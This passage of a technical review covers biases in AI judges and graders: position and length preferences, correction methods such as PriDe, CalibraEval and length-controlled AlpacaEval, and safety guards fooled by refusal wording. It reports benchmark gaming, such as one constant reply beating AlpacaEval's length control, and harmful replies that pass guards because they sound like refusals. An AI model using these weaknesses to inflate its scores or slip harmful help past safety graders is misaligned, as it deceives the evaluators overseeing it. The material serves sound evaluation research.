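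In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) concludes that position bias is now negligible, based on tests with pairs of identical responses. On 50 such pairs, none of five judges had a bias above 0.04, on a scale where 1 means always choosing the same slot. But reversing the order of responses in real pairs changed many verdicts. When Soumik counted these changes as ties, GPT-4o's ties rose from 14 to 83 out of 400 pairs and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 12 to 54. Soumik calls this position sensitivity and treats it as distinct from bias. It includes flips in both directions as well as random variation.

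An evaluator can estimate how many rating changes are random by running the same order twice. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, did this for ten models that rated film reviews on a five-point scale, and compared the changes with those from reversing the numbers on the scale. At temperature 0.7, GPT-5.4 changed 5% of its ratings when the prompt was repeated and 10% when the scale was reversed. DeepSeek V4 Pro changed 16% and 21%, a difference that was not statistically significant, although the 21% alone would have looked like strong evidence of an order effect.

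### Size and direction by judge

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, estimate each judge's position preference from paired verdicts. Let ℓ₁ be the log-odds of choosing x over y when x comes first, and ℓ₂ the same log-odds when y comes first. Their model gives

ℓ₁ = 2θ + 2β and ℓ₂ = 2θ − 2β,

so θ = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂)/4 and β = (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)/4.

Here θ is the preference for x itself, and β is the position preference. A negative β means the judge favours the second reply. θ and β can't be separated if the replies are judged in only one order. The judges returned verdicts, not probabilities, so Zhang and colleagues estimated β statistically from many swapped pairs. The table gives their results on summaries from SummEval. The odds are calculated from β for two equally good summaries, leaving out ties, and the last three columns count the pairs whose verdict changed when the order was swapped.

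| Judge | β | Odds of choosing the second summary over the first | First slot both times | Second slot both times | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.35 | 110 to 1 | 1 | 794 | 113 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | 3.1 to 1 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | 1.2 to 1 | 38 | 68 | 36 |

Zhang and colleagues describe DeepSeek as effectively free of position preference because the credible interval for its β includes zero. But the counts suggest a small preference for the second slot. They split 68 to 38, and a judge with no position preference would produce a split at least that uneven only about once in 200 tries.

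These directions don't carry over to other tasks. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first reply on 21 of 29 questions, the opposite of its preference on summaries. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in model replies, most of the eight judges favoured the second version, Llama-4-Maverick favoured the first, and only GPT-5.4 had an order effect indistinguishable from zero in both test conditions.

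GPT-5.4 looks worse in the largest recent comparison, *Reliability without Validity* by Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026). They gave 21 judges pairs of chat replies from MT-Bench in both orders and measured how far the first reply's win rate was from 50%. The distance was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. These figures don't show which slot each judge favours. Ties could also inflate them, because many ties would push the first reply's win rate below 50% even if the judge favoured neither slot.

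Norman and colleagues conclude that reasoning and frontier models have less position bias, but their figures support this only loosely. GPT-5.4 had the fourth-largest bias of the 21 judges, well above GPT-5.4-mini at 1.3 points and GPT-4o at 4.5. High consistency across repeated runs does not imply low bias, because a judge that always picked the first reply would score a perfect 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B both scored above 0.95 for consistency but had the largest biases.

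Reasoning seems to reduce position bias on multiple-choice questions. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answer through all four positions and measured the largest gap in accuracy between any two. Asking DeepSeek V4 to reason step by step reduced the gap from 8.1 to 1.5 points, and they found almost no position bias in models with extended reasoning. But GPT-5.2 still had a gap of 20.8 points on Chinese questions with step-by-step reasoning. Judges may benefit less than these results suggest, because they often compare replies of similar quality, where even a small fixed preference for one position can decide the verdict.

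Position preference affects a judge's choice much less when one answer is clearly better than the other. Llama-3.1-8B nearly always chose by position when the answers were equally good. It picked the better answer 61% of the time when that answer met one more requirement than the other, and every time when it met five more. Position preference is therefore more likely to distort a comparison between two models of similar safety than one between a safe model and an unsafe one.

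Changing the rubric can reverse a judge's position preference. With the ordinary prompt, Qwen2.5-32B picked the better answer 87% of the time in one order and 78% in the other. With the strict prompt, those rates were 46% and 72%. Usami and colleagues caution that changes in the serving software during the test could have contributed to the reversal.

### Counting disagreement as a tie

The simplest correction works with nothing but verdicts:

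1. Judge the pair with x first.
2. Judge it again with y first, and translate the second verdict back to x or y.
3. Keep the verdict if the two agree, and otherwise record a tie.

Soumik compared this rule with eight other strategies, including a single baseline prompt, for five judges. MT-Bench supplied 400 pairs of chat replies with human preferences. LLMBar supplied 200 adversarial pairs, in which one reply is clearly better but the other has attractive surface features. These are the rates of agreement with the correct or human label:

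| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, swapped | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 80.0% | 78.5% |

Swapping produced only one significant gain in agreement, 4.7 points for Gemini Flash on MT-Bench, and that gain is no longer significant after correcting for the 20 comparisons Soumik made. On LLMBar, swapping lowered agreement for every judge. Soumik reports losses of 3 to 13 points in the text, but the published table shows losses of 1.5 to 11.1. The table does show a 13-point loss for Llama, but under a strategy that combines swapping with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning.

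Most of this difference between the benchmarks comes from how they treat ties. The rule can only turn a choice into a tie, so apart from random variation, it can increase agreement with humans only on pairs that they also called ties. Humans called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, while four of the five judges did so in only 3% or 4% of cases. On LLMBar, one reply is always better, so every tie counts as an error.

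A judge's agreement score on LLMBar can therefore fall even if the judge is no worse at telling good replies from bad. Suppose it chooses by position on 15% of pairs. With a single order, it gets about half of those right by luck. With both orders, its verdicts on those pairs conflict and are all counted as ties, so its score falls by 7.5 points. If ties earned half credit, the expected score would not change. In a safety comparison that allows ties, this rule is a reasonable way to mark pairs that the judge can't decide. If the evaluation has to name a winner, the rule discards information that averaging over the two orders would keep.

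A better prompt can reduce disagreements. Adding a rubric and step-by-step reasoning to the swap cut Claude's ties on MT-Bench from 33% to 12% and raised its agreement from 58.8% to 69.5%. *BayesJudge* includes a proof that judgments without a tie option can't show how often two replies are equally good. Forbidding ties doesn't solve the problem, because the judge then has to choose between equally good replies some other way, possibly by position.

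### Averaging over both orders

If the judge returns scores or probabilities, averaging keeps the strength of each preference. Suppose the judge gives x a probability of 0.90 when x comes first and 0.45 when it comes second. The tie rule records a tie, but the average log-odds are 1.0, a probability of 0.73 for x, so x wins under averaging.

*AgentLens* (2026), an evaluation system for coding agents, does this with signed scores. Let s(A, B) be the score when agent A comes first, positive if the judge favours the agent listed first. Then

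effect = [s(A, B) − s(B, A)]/2 and residual = [s(A, B) + s(B, A)]/2.

If s(A, B) = 3 and s(B, A) = −1, agent A is better by 2 points and the first slot adds 1 point. In a comparison between a strong and a weak model, all five of the system's measures favoured the same model in both orders. This case is easy because a large difference in quality outweighs a moderate position preference.

An alternative is to judge each pair once, in random order, and add an order term to the statistical model that ranks the systems. This is usually the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates a strength for each system such that the difference between two strengths is the log-odds that one beats the other. *OSCAR* (2026) shows that without the order term, the position preference makes the judge look less sensitive to quality than it is. For example, suppose the true difference between two systems and the position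 preference are both 1 in log-odds. The better system wins 88% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. The average is 69%, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.8 instead of 1.

*OSCAR* adds separate terms for position, reply length and whether the reply comes from the judge's own model family. *DIAL* (2026) also estimates order effects inside the ranking model, but does so separately from fitting the judges to human preferences and treats the two as separate goals. These models correct the ranking of systems, but a second call is a more reliable way to recover the verdict on an individual pair that the judge saw only once.

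### PriDe and CalibraEval

Judging every pair twice doubles the cost. PriDe, the method from *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, estimates the preference on a few items and then subtracts it from the rest:

1. Take a small sample of pairs and judge each with the two texts exchanged between "A" and "B".
2. Average the probability of each name over both arrangements and all sampled pairs. This average, the prior, is the estimate of the preference.
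3. Judge every remaining pair once.
4. Divide the probability of each name by its prior, and rescale so that the results sum to 1.

Suppose the prior is 0.60 for "A" and 0.40 for "B", and a new pair gets 0.55 and 0.45. Dividing these by the prior gives 0.92 and 1.13, which rescale to 0.45 and 0.55, so the verdict changes from "A" to "B".

Estimating the judge's prior from reordered pairs uses the same arithmetic as null-input calibration, but the reference is better because the judge reads real replies instead of "N/A". Each text appears under both names, so the sample is balanced whichever reply is better, and the label mix that causes problems for batch calibration doesn't matter. The remaining assumption is that one prior fits every pair.

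*CalibraEval* drops the assumption that the preference multiplies every probability by the same factor. It learns a function g that converts the judge's probability of "A" into a corrected one:

1. For each sampled pair, record the probability of "A" in three arrangements. In s₀, x is "A" and comes first. In s₁, x is still "A" but comes second. In s₂, y is "A" and comes first.
2. Choose g to minimise the sum over pairs of [g(s₀) + g(s₂) − 1]² + [g(s₀) − g(s₁)]² − λ[g(s₀) − g(s₂)]².
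3. Require g never to decrease, so that a higher raw probability can't receive a lower corrected one.
4. Apply g to the remaining pairs, interpolating between the values in the sample.

The first squared term is zero when exchanging the texts exactly reverses the verdict. The second is zero when moving a named reply to the other slot changes nothing. Setting g to 0.5 everywhere would make both terms zero, so the last term rewards a difference between the two cases. Li, Chu and colleagues set λ to 0.5. They enforce the ordering by sorting all the recorded probabilities and building g as a running total of positive increments, which gradient descent adjusts.

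With two replies, both methods can change verdicts only by moving the threshold, as null-input calibration does, so neither improves discrimination. In the example, PriDe moves the threshold for "A" from 0.50 to 0.60.

Li, Chu and colleagues tested six judges on three benchmarks. The table shows agreement between verdicts across the swapped arrangements, averaged over the benchmarks. Scores are Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, multiplied by 100. ChatGPT here is a GPT-3.5 model from 2023.

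| Judge | No correction | Contextual calibration | PriDe | CalibraEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 31.1 | 25.3 | 37.4 | 39.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.6 | 20.1 | 23.7 | 27.6 |
| Qwen-14B | 28.7 | 11.1 | 30.2 | 35.7 |
| Qwen-72B | 77.5 | 72.7 | 77.9 | 80.0 |
| ChatGPT | 40.7 | 36.5 | 44.0 | 45.8 |
| GPT-4o | 78.1 | 75.4 | 77.5 | 78.5 |

Contextual calibration with "N/A" in place of both replies made every judge less consistent, and the method has also failed on other tasks with two texts. PriDe noticeably helped Llama-3-8B and ChatGPT but did little for judges that were already consistent. Instructing the judges to ignore position, length and option names made five of the six less consistent.

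*CalibraEval* raised consistency for all six judges, but it optimises consistency directly, so accuracy is a more independent test. For the three weaker judges in the main comparison, accuracy rose by 0.3 to 3.6 points, depending on the benchmark. PriDe's effect ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 3.6. Li, Chu and colleagues did not compare either method with plain averaging over both orders. Their main results also use the whole test set to fit the corrections, which requires judging every pair in several arrangements and so doesn't reduce the number of judgements. In a separate test with ChatGPT, fitting on a tenth of the data produced most of the improvement.

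### PriDe and contextual calibration on the same tasks

Wang and colleagues tested PriDe and contextual calibration with Qwen3-8B on five tasks with ordered labels, including hate speech and offensive language. The prompts contained five examples of each label. The researchers reversed which number stood for which label and counted how many predictions changed.

Neither PriDe nor contextual calibration made the model more stable. PriDe raised accuracy by 0.9 percentage points but also raised the share of changed predictions by 0.7 points. Contextual calibration lowered accuracy by 2.9 points and raised the share of changed predictions by 3.3 points. Averaging predictions over the two numberings lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. Because averaging merges the two versions, there are no changed predictions to count.

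PriDe's failure here may be specific to this kind of change. A prior over numbers can correct a model that favours "4" in both versions of the prompt, but not one that sometimes ignores the new meanings and keeps treating 5 as "very positive". The examples in the prompt may also have left less for PriDe to correct, since Li, Chu and colleagues found that adding examples reduced the benefit of both PriDe and *CalibraEval*. PriDe's failure here is a reason to check it before using it on a numbered harm scale, but it doesn't show that PriDe fails on pairs of replies.

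### The order of options in a rubric

A judge that grades a single reply has no second reply to swap, but its prompt may still list the possible scores in some order. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested whether that order matters. They changed only each score's place in the list and kept its description, so a 5 always meant the same thing. For a five-point scale, they used the five rotations of 1 to 5 and the five rotations of 5 to 1. Across these ten orders, every score appears twice in each place, so a judge with no position preference should choose each place 20% of the time.

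When judging summaries, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first option 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. Gemma-3-27B favored the last option, choosing it 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-120B chose each position close to 20% of the time. Reordering the replies changed which one was judged best on 15% to 41% of prompts.

Xu and colleagues then averaged ten scores per item, either from balanced orders or from ten runs of the usual order. The balanced orders gave a significantly higher correlation with human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, and never a significantly lower one. The gains were mainly in strongly biased judges. The correlation rose by 0.075 on stories and 0.083 on summaries for GPT-OSS-20B, but by only about 0.02 on each for GPT-OSS-120B. One exception was Qwen3.5-27B, which had a clear position preference on summaries but showed only a nonsignificant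 gain of 0.011 there.

As with reversed scales, some of the gain probably comes from averaging rather than from correcting for position. At temperature zero, ten runs of the same prompt return almost the same score, so averaging runs in the usual order helps little. Random orders worked about as well as exactly balanced ones in 10 of the 12 combinations, and Xu and colleagues credit the improvement to combining different orders. Whatever the cause, evaluators can get most of the gain with fewer than ten orders. For judges that improved, three orders gave about two-thirds of the gain and five gave about 85%.

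The same preference could affect a safety grader whose prompt lists "safe" before "unsafe". When Xu and colleagues varied the number of options, five of the six judges had their weakest position preference with three or five options, and the preference was strongest with two or nine. Printing two options in both orders takes only one extra call per reply. When a prompt asks for scores on several criteria at once, the order of the criteria also shifts the scores.

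### Cost and remaining preferences

The methods differ considerably in how many calls they need and what the judge must return. The table assumes 1,000 items and, for PriDe and *CalibraEval*, a calibration sample of 100.

| Method | Calls | What the judge must return |
|---|---|---|
| Random order, with an order term in the ranking model | 1,000 | Verdicts |
| PriDe | 1,100 | Probabilities |
| CalibraEval | 1,200 | Probabilities |
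| Swap, with disagreements as ties | 2,000 | Verdicts |
| Average over both orders | 2,000 | Scores or probabilities |
| Rubric options in three to five orders | 3,000 to 5,000 | Scores |

The methods that need fewer judge calls rely on an estimate of the judge's position preference, which can go out of date when the prompt or task changes. Judging every pair in both orders measures the preference each time, so it is safer for comparing closely matched models. Random order may be enough for a judge like Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose measured preference on MT-Bench was almost zero.

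None of these methods removes a preference for a feature of the reply itself, because the feature moves with the text. In Soumik's experiment, four of the five judges strongly preferred an answer formatted with headings and bullet points to the same content in plain prose. The bias ranged from 0.40 to 0.76 for those four and was 0.10 for GPT-4o. Swapping the order of the answers changed the bias by at most 0.06. A preference for length, or for replies from the judge's own model family, also survives reordering, so the judge's verdicts look stable despite the bias.

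## Length preferences and statistical length control

Reordering the responses does not remove a judge's preference for length, so that preference needs its own correction. The correction must separate the judge's preference for extra words from its preference for the content they add.

### Padding tests

One way to separate length from quality is to add words without adding content. For 50 pairs of answers, Soumik had a language model expand answers averaging 64 words to an average of 178, with instructions to add no new facts, so the correct verdict was always a tie. The length score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. In another 25 pairs, one answer was complete and the other was the same answer cut to about 40% of its length, so the longer one was better.

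| Judge | Length score, plain prompt | Length score, with rubric, reasoning and swapping | Chose the complete answer, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 100% |

With the plain prompt, three judges favoured longer answers, GPT-4o was close to neutral and Claude slightly favoured shorter ones. Claude's score reflects a net difference of only six pairs, which could easily be chance unless Claude called nearly all the other pairs ties. The more elaborate prompt raised Claude's agreement with humans on MT-Bench, but also turned both Claude's and GPT-4o's length scores positive. The direction of a length preference therefore depends on both the judge and the prompt. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, so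 newer ones need to be tested separately.

A judge that always chose the longer text would score 100% on the cut answers, so this test is informative mainly for GPT-4o and Claude, which had no clear preference for length and still recognised the complete answer. In 16 of the 50 padded pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original, so the score on the padded pairs partly reflects a preference between original and rewritten text.

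### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

A padding test measures the judge's preference but doesn't correct a ranking of models. The best-known statistical correction was built in 2024 for AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which a judge compares each model's replies with those of a fixed baseline model. GPT-4 Turbo was both the judge and the baseline. A model's win rate was the average probability the judge assigned to its reply being better. Length had a large effect on win rates. Telling the baseline model to be detailed raised its win rate against its own ordinary replies from 50.0% to 64.3%, and telling it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

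Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if both models' replies had the same length. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(m beats b on x) = σ[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(Δ/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x].

As before, σ converts log-odds into a probability. The three terms are:

- **Model.** θ_m − θ_b is the general difference in strength between the evaluated model m and the baseline b.
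- **Length.** Δ is the length of m's reply minus the length of b's, and s is the standard deviation of Δ over the instructions. The tanh function levels off at −1 and 1, so each additional word matters less once the difference is large. φ is the weight on length, fitted separately for each model.
- **Instruction.** γ_x is the difficulty of instruction x for the baseline, and ψ_m − ψ_b is the effect of that difficulty on m's chances.

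The length-controlled win rate comes from setting the length term to zero, predicting the probability for every instruction again, and averaging. Suppose that θ_m − θ_b = −0.4, φ = 1, ψ_m − ψ_b = 1 and s = 200 words, and that there are only two instructions:

| | Instruction 1 | Instruction 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra words in m's reply (Δ) | 200 | 400 |
| Length term | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Instruction term | 0.3 | −0.3 |
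| Log-odds with the length term | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Probability that m wins | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Log-odds without the length term | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| Probability that m wins at equal length | 0.48 | 0.33 |

The win rate falls from 61% to 40%, so the model that seemed better than the baseline now seems worse. The result still behaves like a win rate, since a model compared with itself scores 50% and swapping the two models turns 40% into 60%.

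On the real benchmark, the correction narrowed the range of the baseline model's win rates across the concise, ordinary and detailed prompts from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. A version of GPT-4 from June 2023, whose replies were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places, and several open models with long replies fell eight places. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two anonymous models' replies, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, though the evidence that this was a real improvement was modest (p = 0.07).

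The regression estimates φ, the weight on length, from differences between instructions. If a model's replies are always longer than the baseline's by about the same amount, the length term is nearly constant, and the regression can't separate its effect from the model's strength. The fitting procedure penalises large values of φ, so a uniformly wordy model may keep much of its advantage.

The penalty addresses the second case, in which bad replies are also short. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's replies to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The ordinary win rate was 3.7%. Without the penalty, the regression attributed the losses to shortness and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. The penalty reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the ordinary rate. Length control does not protect against deliberate cheating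 in general. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% by giving the same reply to every instruction.

AlpacaEval's judge and baseline are now old, but evaluators still use the same kind of adjustment. LMSYS (2024) added length and counts of headers, bold text and lists to the Bradley–Terry model behind Chatbot Arena's rankings. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a 2025 ranking that controls for length, formatting and loading time. Both rankings use human votes, so the adjustment applies to human judges as well as language models.

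In *NoeVera*, Guha Neogi, Mastorakis and colleagues (2026) tested research assistants for configuring language model servers and used a regression to adjust every judge score to a common reply length of 1,240 words. Each score changed by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the rankings stayed the same. Such a small change can mean that length had little effect on the judges' scores, or that the systems wrote replies of similar length.

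### Comparing replies of similar length

Matching avoids the regression by comparing each reply with a reference answer of about the same length. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo write five sets of reference answers to the AlpacaEval instructions, one for each 200-word range up to 1,000 words. The judge compares a 350-word reply, for example, with the reference from the 200-to-400-word set.

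They tested three kinds of GPT-4 Turbo reply: concise, detailed, and written with a prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic. Human raters compared the same pairs as the judge. These are the win rates:

| Replies | Humans, ordinary reference | Judge, ordinary reference | Judge, length-controlled | Humans, matched reference | Judge, matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
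| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that length control is unreliable because length-controlled win rates differ from human win rates by up to 24 points, while the judge's win rates on length-matched pairs differ by about one. But length-controlled win rates predict verdicts at equal length, and the paper compares them with human verdicts on replies of unequal length, so the two should differ. Human verdicts on length-matched pairs are a fairer standard. Length-controlled win rates differ from those by 5.7 points on average, and uncorrected win rates by 11.6.

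By this standard, the regression removes about half of the error and matching removes most of it. The regression's largest error is on the replies written for detail, relevance and logic, where its estimate is 9.5 points too low. A likely reason is that these replies were longer and better, and the regression removed some of the improvement along with the length.

The human column also shows that people preferred the detailed replies to the concise ones by about as much as the judge did. Humans therefore shared much of the judge's preference for length in this experiment, which makes it harder to call that preference a bias. Dubois and colleagues note that AlpacaEval's early design did not correct for length because human raters had shown similar preferences. This became a problem when developers could raise a model's score by making it wordier.

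Hu and colleagues argue that length affects the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, mainly through the amount of information in a reply. When they pasted the same reply three times, it lost to the single copy more often than it won. Replies padded with broad, unrelated detail also lost, so the judge was not simply favoring longer text. The comparison of concise and detailed replies is less conclusive on its own, because the prompts changed length and information together.

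Matching can also show how much of an apparent improvement depends on length. Hu and colleagues compared versions of TÜLU 2, an open model, before and after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies and tends to make it wordier. On ordinary AlpacaEval, the training raised the win rate by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points for the small, medium and large versions. With length-matched references, the gains were 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points, so length explains about a third of the small model's gain and a sixth of the large one's.

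The method requires a reference answer at every length, and a model told to write 900 words about a simple question may pad its answer, which makes the reference easier to beat. The length bands are also wide, so a 210-word reply can be compared with a 390-word one.

A simpler alternative to the regression averages two win rates, one for instructions where the model's reply was longer than the baseline's and one for instructions where it was shorter. Dubois and colleagues found that this reduced the variation caused by asking for more or less detail to 15%, while the regression reduced it to 10%. The simpler method was also much easier to cheat. Cutting bad replies short raised the score by 40.8 points, because when only a few replies are longer than the baseline's, those few make up half of the score.

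### Reward models that penalise long answers

Developers can also try to remove a length preference when they train the judge. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested the results in five reward models, which give replies numerical scores that developers use to train other models. For each of a set of school maths problems, the study used an incorrect answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171 words, and a wordy rewrite of the correct answer of about 477 words. A model that scores answers only on correctness should prefer each correct version to the incorrect answer equally often.

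| Reward model | Preferred the concise correct answer | Preferred the wordy correct answer | Wordy, after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The older model strongly favoured longer answers. The four newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to remove that preference, lost between 7.5 and 25 points of accuracy when the correct answer was long. Fein and colleagues attribute this to over-correction, which is an inference because they did not train the same model with and without the selected data. The penalty may be specific to this kind of task, since the same four models tended to give longer replies higher scores on RewardBench 2, a broader benchmark.

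Their fix works on a reward model's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes the score:

1. Record the final-layer activations for wordy and concise correct answers to the same questions.
2. Subtract the concise average from the wordy average, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p.
3. For every new reply with activations h, remove the part that lies along p: h′ = h − (p · h)p.
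4. Compute the score from h′.

Because the method removes a direction instead of adding a fixed bonus or penalty, the same procedure works on models that favour length and models that penalise it. The method closed most of the gap in three of the newer models, but less than a third in Skywork-Llama-8B. The direction separates rewritten answers from originals, so it may also capture effects of the rewriting other than length.

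The older model's result shows the limit of any such correction. Its 83.7% accuracy on wordy answers came almost entirely from its length preference, and without that preference it did slightly worse than guessing. On RewardBench 2, the correction lowered average accuracy across the five models only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The correction requires access to a model's activations, which rules out most commercial judges.

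Fein and colleagues also found that a correction can weaken the correlation between length and reward across prompts without weakening it among replies to the same prompt. They tested an earlier method that fits one relationship between length and reward for all prompts. On AlpacaEval instructions, it cut the average size of the correlation from 0.32 to 0.04 when they pooled replies to different prompts. Among replies to the same prompt, the average size rose from 0.10 to 0.12, and the correlation changed from positive to negative in three of the five models. Their own method reduced the same-prompt average to about 0.04.

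They see the same weakness in length-controlled AlpacaEval, since it also learns its adjustment across instructions. This matters more for choosing the best of several replies to one prompt than for ranking models on a whole benchmark. When the reward models chose among 64 answers to each maths problem, the single-relationship method lowered average accuracy from 62.1% to 61.2%, and removing the direction raised it to 62.8%. All of that gain came from the older model, and average accuracy barely changed for the four newer ones.

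### When length carries the harm

Dubois and colleagues treat length as an unwanted mediator, meaning that the choice of model affects the verdict through length and this effect should be removed. This can be wrong for a safety grader. Detailed instructions for a dangerous procedure are longer than vague ones because they contain more usable steps, which the grader is supposed to detect.

Suppose a judge compares two models' replies to decide which is more harmful. Each extra usable step in a reply adds 0.5 to the log-odds that the judge picks it as more harmful. The judge also has a slight preference for length, so each extra word adds 0.002. If model A's replies contain four more steps than model B's, and each step takes 50 words, A's replies are 200 words longer. The log-odds that the judge picks A are then 2.0 from the steps plus 0.4 from the words, which gives a probability of 92%. Without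 the length preference, the probability would be 88%, which is the correct figure.

A regression that uses only length and verdicts can't separate the effect of usable steps from the effect of length. It estimates an effect of 0.012 per word, six times the true preference, and setting the length difference to zero leaves a probability of 50%. The correction increases the error from four points to 38 and makes the more harmful model look no worse than the other. Real replies also vary in length for reasons unrelated to their usable steps, so the regression would usually remove only part of the difference.

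Refusals make length control harder because they are often a sentence or two, while replies that comply can run to pages. A regression that sets their lengths equal has to predict verdicts on long refusals and very short replies that give instructions, and the data may contain few of either. Matching replies by length avoids these predictions by dropping pairs whose lengths differ too much, but the remaining pairs may no longer represent the models. The right adjustment also differs between kinds of harm. A threat can be as harmful in one line as in ten, but a synthesis route is usually less harmful when it is that short, so a single weight on length for a whole benchmark would be wrong for at least one of them.

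A padding test suits safety grading better because the evaluator controls what changes. Adding harmless filler to a reply should not change its harm score, while replacing usable steps with filler of the same length should lower it. In the example, padding would reveal the true effect of 0.002 per word, and subtracting 0.4 from the log-odds would then give the correct 88%. The test assumes that artificial filler affects the judge the same way a model's natural wordiness does, and estimating a small effect takes more than 50 pairs. If padding doesn't change the verdict, it is safer to report uncorrected harm scores alongside each model's average reply length.

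## Tone and stock phrases in safety verdicts

Apologies, disclaimers and refusals are harder to correct for than padding, because in most replies they are evidence of safety. A model that apologises has usually declined the request. A grader that relies on this association is usually right, but it fails when a reply sounds like a refusal and still gives harmful help.

### How refusal wording comes to stand for safety

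Guard models learn from their training data to associate refusal wording with safety. Developers need both safe and harmful replies to harmful prompts. They often get the safe replies from models with safety training, which tend to refuse, and the harmful ones from models without it. As a result, refusal wording appears almost only in replies labeled "harmless".

Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, measured how often refusals are labelled harmless in two public datasets. WildGuardMix, the dataset used to train WildGuard, has 21,286 replies to harmful prompts. Of these, 10,651 are refusals, all labelled harmless. In GR-Train, the training data for a family of guards called GuardReasoner, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled harmful. The odds against a harmful label are therefore about 172 to 1, which is a log-odds of −5.1 for "harmful". A guard that learned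 to apply these odds to any reply worded as a refusal would need very strong evidence elsewhere in the reply to flag it.

Preference data shows the same pattern. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) found that in RewardBench 2's safety items, the odds that a reply is the preferred one are 25.5 times as high if it contains apologetic language. But an association in the data doesn't prove that a model uses it. In the same paper, one of two older text classifiers trained on the same examples relied on surface features that the other ignored.

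Feng and colleagues therefore tested nine guards, comparing the effects of refusal wording and neutral sentences in harmful replies. In some guards, refusal wording changed many more correct "harmful" verdicts than neutral sentences did, and the guards trained on the two audited datasets were the most affected. Refusal wording had little more effect than neutral text on two guards trained on another dataset, Aegis2. Aegis2's developers had added 5,200 synthetic safe replies, many of which explain the harm, offer other help or redirect the conversation. The guards also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't prove that the data made the difference. Smaller guards were generally more affected than larger ones from the same family.

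Some of the guards also give a separate verdict on whether the reply is a refusal. In many cases the harm verdict changed but the refusal verdict did not, so mistaking the reply for a refusal is only part of the explanation.

Surface cues can also make a harmless reply look harmful. In *SARSteer* (2025), which evaluates models that take audio input, the judge flagged 43 of the 314 replies that human annotators considered safe, apparently because of words associated with a dangerous topic. In the Chinese safety benchmark *Who judges the judges?*, some judges relied on the apparent task instead of the reply's content. One guard treated a translation request as harmless and missed a harmful claim in the translation, while another flagged nearly all the safe replies in several role-play formats.

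### Apologies in pairwise comparisons

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested how much tone and stock phrases affect a judge choosing the safer of two replies. They used 11 judges from five model families and 2,303 pairs of replies to prompts about misinformation, self-harm, toxicity, sexual content and child sexual abuse material.

In the first test, the judge compares a reply with a copy that has one added feature, such as an apology. The correct verdict is a tie. The score is the percentage of comparisons that the altered copy wins minus the percentage that the original wins. In the second test, the replies come from two different models. The researchers add the feature to all of one model's replies and measure the change in that model's win rate, in percentage points. They average results over both orders of the replies, except when testing the effect of position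 itself.

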